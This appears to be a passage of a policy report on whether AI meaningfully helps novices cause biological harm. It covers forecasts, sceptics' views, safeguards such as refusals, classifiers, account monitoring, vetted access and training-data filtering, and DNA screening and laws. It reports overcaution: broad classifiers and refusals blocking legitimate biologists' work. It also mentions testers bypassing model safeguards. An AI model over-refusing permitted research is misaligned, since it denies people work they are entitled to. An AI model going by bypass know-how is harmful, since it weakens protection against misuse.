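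Since 2025, developers' judgments of the novice threat have mostly been biased toward caution. Anthropic and OpenAI required strong evidence to declare a model safe, and when they lacked it, they acted as though the model was dangerous.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters try to estimate how likely a catastrophe is rather than rate individual models. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published a survey of 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The institute asked them to estimate the annual risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths or comparable economic damage.

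The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' estimate rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%. Over ten years, the experts' figures correspond to a risk of about 3% without that capability and 14% with it, and the superforecasters' figures to about 4% and 7%. The two groups nearly agreed about the risk without that capability and disagreed mainly about how much the capability would increase it.

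The experts also estimated the risk if developers protected their models against misuse and the law required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Their median estimate fell to 0.4%, so they expected the two measures together to remove roughly nine-tenths of the added risk. This is their opinion of how well safeguards would work, and they gave it before most of today's safeguards existed.

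#### Wrong in both directions

Most of the forecasters did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025, before the institute published the study.

The forecasts do not establish that the risk immediately rose to 1.5% a year. People who imagine a capability arriving in the 2030s may also imagine cheaper equipment, better robots and more capable AI in general, all of which could raise their estimates. The capability arrived years early, without those other changes. The forecasters also gave their highest estimates for hypothetical trials in which AI helped people, not for the written test. The question covered epidemics caused by anyone, including states and skilled groups, so novices account for an unknown part of the estimated risk.

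Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. They expected far more of Active Site's AI-assisted beginners to finish than actually did. The two episodes suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test and overestimated how much an AI that passed it would help a beginner. The superforecasters came closest to the trial's result, which is a modest reason to take seriously the smaller increase in risk they forecast.

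More recent estimates differ. Forecasters who had seen the trial's results expected later models to raise the completion rate only slowly. Righetti's calculation implies a sevenfold increase in the annual risk, more than either group gave in the institute's survey.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious than the headlines about individual models and gives no probability. It finds that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. It also concludes that it is hard to tell how far material barriers still hold attackers back.

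### How sceptics read the same record

A sceptic could say that a long list of precautionary ratings adds little to the evidence. If Anthropic, OpenAI and later an international panel all report that nobody can rule out the danger, they may be describing the same gap in knowledge three times. The panel cites the companies' decisions, which rest largely on tests that Epoch AI found uninformative about amateurs. Further ratings on the same basis would reflect developers' continued caution without showing that beginners had become more capable.

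The laboratory evidence also supports the sceptics more than the surveys do. Companies often ask specialists to judge these risks, but the virologists made the least accurate predictions about the Active Site trial. If they overestimate what beginners can do even without AI, they may also overestimate the danger of an impressive answer from a model.

The thresholds are also open to objections that sceptics have raised elsewhere. A "High" rating for help with creating a known threat does not account for the difficulty of turning an agent into a weapon, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses, or the rarity of intent, which Batalis stresses. On this view, a capability rating is evidence about only one of the many factors that determine the risk, and the others may be very small.

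These arguments are better reasons not to treat a risk rating as a prediction than they are reasons to do nothing. Neither a trial of mid-2025 models nor the small number of past attacks can rule out that today's AI would substantially help an attacker.

A sceptic about the risk can still support safeguards. Someone who thinks there is only a one-in-twenty chance that a model gives novices dangerous help would still want safeguards if going without them could do 50 times as much harm as having them. The same person could reasonably object when others cite those safeguards as proof that the danger is real.

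## What is known about safeguards

The novice threat model assumes that safeguards fail to stop the attacker. Some safeguards operate inside the AI service, where the developer controls them. Others, such as checks on DNA orders and laws on dangerous materials, apply to physical goods whether or not the attacker has used AI.

An attacker would normally have to get past several of these layers. If three independent safeguards each missed one novice in five, together they would miss fewer than one in 100 (0.2³ = 0.008). If each missed half of all experts, one expert in eight would get through. Real safeguards are less independent, because someone whose project seems legitimate enough to pass one check will often pass the next. Even so, a safeguard with obvious flaws can be worth having as one of several, and losing two layers at once would greatly increase the share of attackers who get through.

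### Refusals and classifiers

The simplest safeguard is refusal training, in which developers teach a model to decline dangerous requests. It applies to every user and adds little to running costs. The public evidence for it is mixed. On ABC-Bench, four of the eight models refused all or nearly all attempts at the dual-use problem. But most novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty with safeguards, perhaps because many of their questions were harmless. A model also usually cannot confirm that a user works on vaccines, so it may refuse legitimate researchers as well as attackers.

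Classifiers are separate AI systems that add a second check by examining requests and answers, and they can stop a reply before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes classifiers that work in real time and block only a narrow class of harmful information. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that a research version increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by about 24%.

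Safeguards became a greater burden on biologists in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered most biology and chemistry requests instead, and users received a notice when this happened. Anthropic said the change was too broad, but that it wanted to release the model quickly and would narrow the safeguards later.

The fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects, including cybersecurity. That average is a poor measure of how often it affected scientists. If biologists and chemists accounted for 3% of sessions, for example, the fallback could have affected every one of theirs without the overall rate reaching 5%.

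Anthropic gave two reasons for the broader coverage. It was concerned that well-resourced attackers might seek help with high-risk research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. The first reason concerns experts more than novices. Much of the new burden on legitimate biologists therefore comes from guarding against well-resourced attackers rather than beginners.

Testers have bypassed the safeguards on AI models, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent this completely. It aims to make bypassing them slow and costly enough that it can detect a bypass before anyone uses it at scale. Most of the robustness tests it describes for Fable 5 involve cyberattacks, so they are only indirect evidence about robustness in biology.

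More direct evidence would come from a trial that gave some novices a model with safeguards and others the same model without them. Neither of the main laboratory trials made that comparison. Active Site removed the classifiers for everyone in its AI group, and Los Alamos used a harmless procedure that was unlikely to trigger refusals. Both trials can help estimate how much AI might add to a novice's abilities, but not how much safeguards would reduce that help.

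### Monitoring and vetted access

Staff and automated systems monitor accounts for signs of misuse over a longer period than a single reply. If they find any, the company can suspend the account or contact the police. Anthropic said in 2025 that it monitored activity across all its models, including those without the special classifiers.

Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of business customers' data for Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability. It says this will help it find attacks spread over many requests and correct false alarms. It promises to log every time a person looks at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. Even a short retention period may be a serious drawback for a laboratory with unpublished results or patient information.

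The operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 and 2026 show that monitoring can find sophisticated users, but not what share of them it finds. The Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI shows that, after detection, someone still has to decide which users are dangerous enough to report.

Trusted access makes safeguards less of a hindrance to researchers by lifting some restrictions for people the developer has vetted. Anthropic's biology programme gives selected researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned to start with a small number of people from a range of life science organisations.

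Governments are beginning to use similar arrangements. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the non-profit trusted access to their models, and Google DeepMind "will look to provide" the same.

Vetting should be especially effective against a novice, who has no research record or institution to support an application. It may also shut out honest people who lack those things, such as scientists at small companies or in countries that the developer knows little about. The announcements describe the intended users but don't report how many legitimate applicants the programmes reject. Vetting also wouldn't exclude every dangerous person. If the FBI was right, a respected government scientist sent the 2001 anthrax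 letters.

### Why novices may be easier to stop than experts

Experts can often pass off dangerous work as legitimate research, which a novice would struggle to do. Novices also need more help, and someone who asks for advice at every step gives a monitoring system many chances to detect the plot. A specialist may need help with only one difficult problem.

Beginners' questions resemble those of students, so inexperience alone is not a warning sign. Safeguards gain their advantage over novice attackers from context: what the person is trying to do, whether they have a plausible reason, and how their requests fit together.

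Agents make that context harder to see. An agent normally divides a project into small tasks, such as looking up a paper, cleaning a spreadsheet or comparing prices. Many of these tasks are the same in harmless and harmful projects, so a classifier that examines each request separately may find nothing unusual. The Moscow procurement manager's requests were ordinary tasks of this kind.

Examining a whole account can give stronger evidence that a user is planning an attack than examining a single request. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a certain kind of request is twice as common among such users as among everyone else. One such request raises the odds only to about two in a million. Ten independent signals of the same strength would raise the odds 1,024-fold, to about one in 1,000.

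The true gain would be smaller because real signals are not independent. Someone working on a vaccine, for example, may have good reasons for a series of related requests. Even a smaller gain makes Anthropic's longer data retention more relevant to agents than to single questions.

Agents can also help investigators by leaving written plans that reveal the aim, as the manager's briefings did. Whether agents make detection harder overall therefore depends on how much of the work the developer can see.

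### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also leave hazardous material out of a model's training data. This limits the dangerous information the model can reveal, even if its refusals fail.

The best-known public test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several fairly small models from scratch, some of them on data without texts related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about the subject, but about as well on unrelated tests. They were also far more resistant to later attempts to teach them the missing material than models with earlier kinds of protection. The researchers still recommended combining filtering with other safeguards.

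This result may not fully apply to the largest models, which may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering could also hinder science more than general tests suggest. Much knowledge about dangerous viruses is dual use, and a model that lacks it would be less useful to people who develop treatments. A developer can switch off a classifier for a vetted researcher in minutes, but restoring missing knowledge requires more training or a separate model.

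### Open-weight models

Scientists value open-weight models, which they can run and alter themselves, because they can keep confidential data in-house, repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, and adapt the model to their field. But the developer cannot monitor private use, limit it to vetted people, or recall copies that have been downloaded. Refusal training and classifiers also offer less protection when the user controls the software.

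In the earlier example with three safeguards, removing two would raise the share of novices who get through from fewer than one in 100 to one in five. Those numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the remaining safeguards matter more with open-weight models. Filtered training data, DNA screening, controls on materials and police work do not depend on the developer's ability to monitor users.

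Developers of closed models also worry that others will copy their models' abilities. Anthropic uses classifiers on Fable 5 to look for distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers. The company warns that distillation could produce models with nearly the same abilities but without appropriate safeguards.

Makers of open-weight models vary widely in what they disclose about biological testing. Meta published the results of its human trials for Llama 3, while the Future of Life Institute found no published biological tests from DeepSeek for R1. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI altered a version to imitate deliberate misuse, tested it, and concluded that this version did not reach the "High" level. Testing an altered model is more relevant than testing the unaltered one because users can make changes too.

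### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and checks that the customer is a real person or organisation with a legitimate use. Screening could interrupt a plot during acquisition, even if the attacker had a good plan.

According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private groups developed nucleic acid screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily, and the US government first issued guidance in 2010. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the US health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), describes later guidance that advised suppliers to verify who would receive sensitive sequences and to keep records.

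*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four recently updated screening programs and found them effective, but called for new approaches as AI design tools improve. Software tests are good evidence about one part of screening, but they don't measure how well suppliers check customers or handle an alarm.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes goals for 2030 that cover more of the system. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. The paper also calls for public documents to be vague enough that nobody can tell which suppliers are less strict. That is sensible, but it means the public will never see some of the best evidence on how well screening works.

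They also aim to keep genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain. Screening software need not be expensive. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists several free programs and reports that many companies in the industry favour mandatory screening. The larger burden may be staff time and delays when the software flags an innocent order.

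Records of DNA synthesis orders can be useful even when screening doesn't flag an order. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* argues that investigators could use them to trace a threat to its source, and that knowing this makes people less likely to misuse DNA. The argument is plausible, but deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the attempts people decided not to make.

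### Controls on materials

Governments restricted dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemicals long before language models existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare certain chemicals and accept inspections. In the United States, laboratories must register before working with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff with access must pass a security check. Britain regulates a similar list under the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. According to a survey for users of synthetic DNA by DSIT and RAND Europe, those users must also comply with the act when they handle related genetic material.

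These controls restrict access to materials, which an AI's advice cannot provide. The evidence that they work is mostly indirect. Attacks have been rare, but a lack of skill or intent could also explain that. Anthropic argued in 2025 that advances in biotechnology might have weakened some of the material barriers that once gave society a "passive" defence. If so, the rarity of past attacks is a less reliable guide to future risk.

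The controls require researchers to have licences, secure storage and background checks, and they slow collaboration across borders. This burden falls mainly on specialised laboratories, whereas a broad AI classifier can affect a student with a homework question.

### What the law requires

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways for governments to expand screening: voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding, and mandatory rules. The United Kingdom relies mainly on guidance and the United States on funding conditions, while the European Commission has proposed mandatory rules.

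#### United States

The White House issued a screening policy on 5 November 2026 to replace its 2024 framework. Organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, describes a new system in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology will set standards and verify the screening services. The old system relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. Suppliers must send orders through a verified service, check their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers.

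In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative praises the policy for its independent tests and penalties. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases but could also make them overcautious.

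NTI wants Congress to apply the screening rules to the whole market, and bipartisan bills in both chambers would expand the legal requirements. A law would also be more durable than an executive policy, which a later president can revise, or NIST's work, which depends on funding. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them.

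State law sets the clearest duties for AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models help someone with biological or chemical weapons. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law relies mostly on disclosure and lets developers choose many of their own safeguards.

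A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to leading models. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this licensing in practice. Developers therefore have few explicit federal duties, but the government has shown that it can stop a release.

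A separate White House policy from July covers high-risk life sciences research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health as saying it will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work.

#### European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. An accompanying code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers must assess. The act relaxes some requirements for open-source models, but not for the most capable ones.

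DNA screening comes under a different proposal, the European Biotech Act. The proposal's text, published by the Council of the EU, argues for common rules because national ones differ or do not exist. *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, says the act would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for DNA-making equipment. An advisory group would also watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported progress in June on a separate directive that accompanies the proposed regulation.

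#### United Kingdom

The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers the companies that supply synthetic DNA and the people who use it. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report said in July that ministers would decide within a year whether to give the guidance legal force. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that one option was to amend existing law to make laboratories verify that their customers were legitimate.

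In the same report, the government promised to look at options for legislation on dual-use risks from AI in biology "as soon as parliamentary time allows". That government has since left office, so the timetable may change. For now, Britain has no equivalent of the EU's general duties for AI developers. It relies largely on cooperation, including companies letting the AI Security Institute test their models.

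Cooperation with AI companies has a practical advantage, because they often learn about a new ability before any government does. But *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own valuable models. The paper proposes a permanent forum where developers and outside security experts would decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits.
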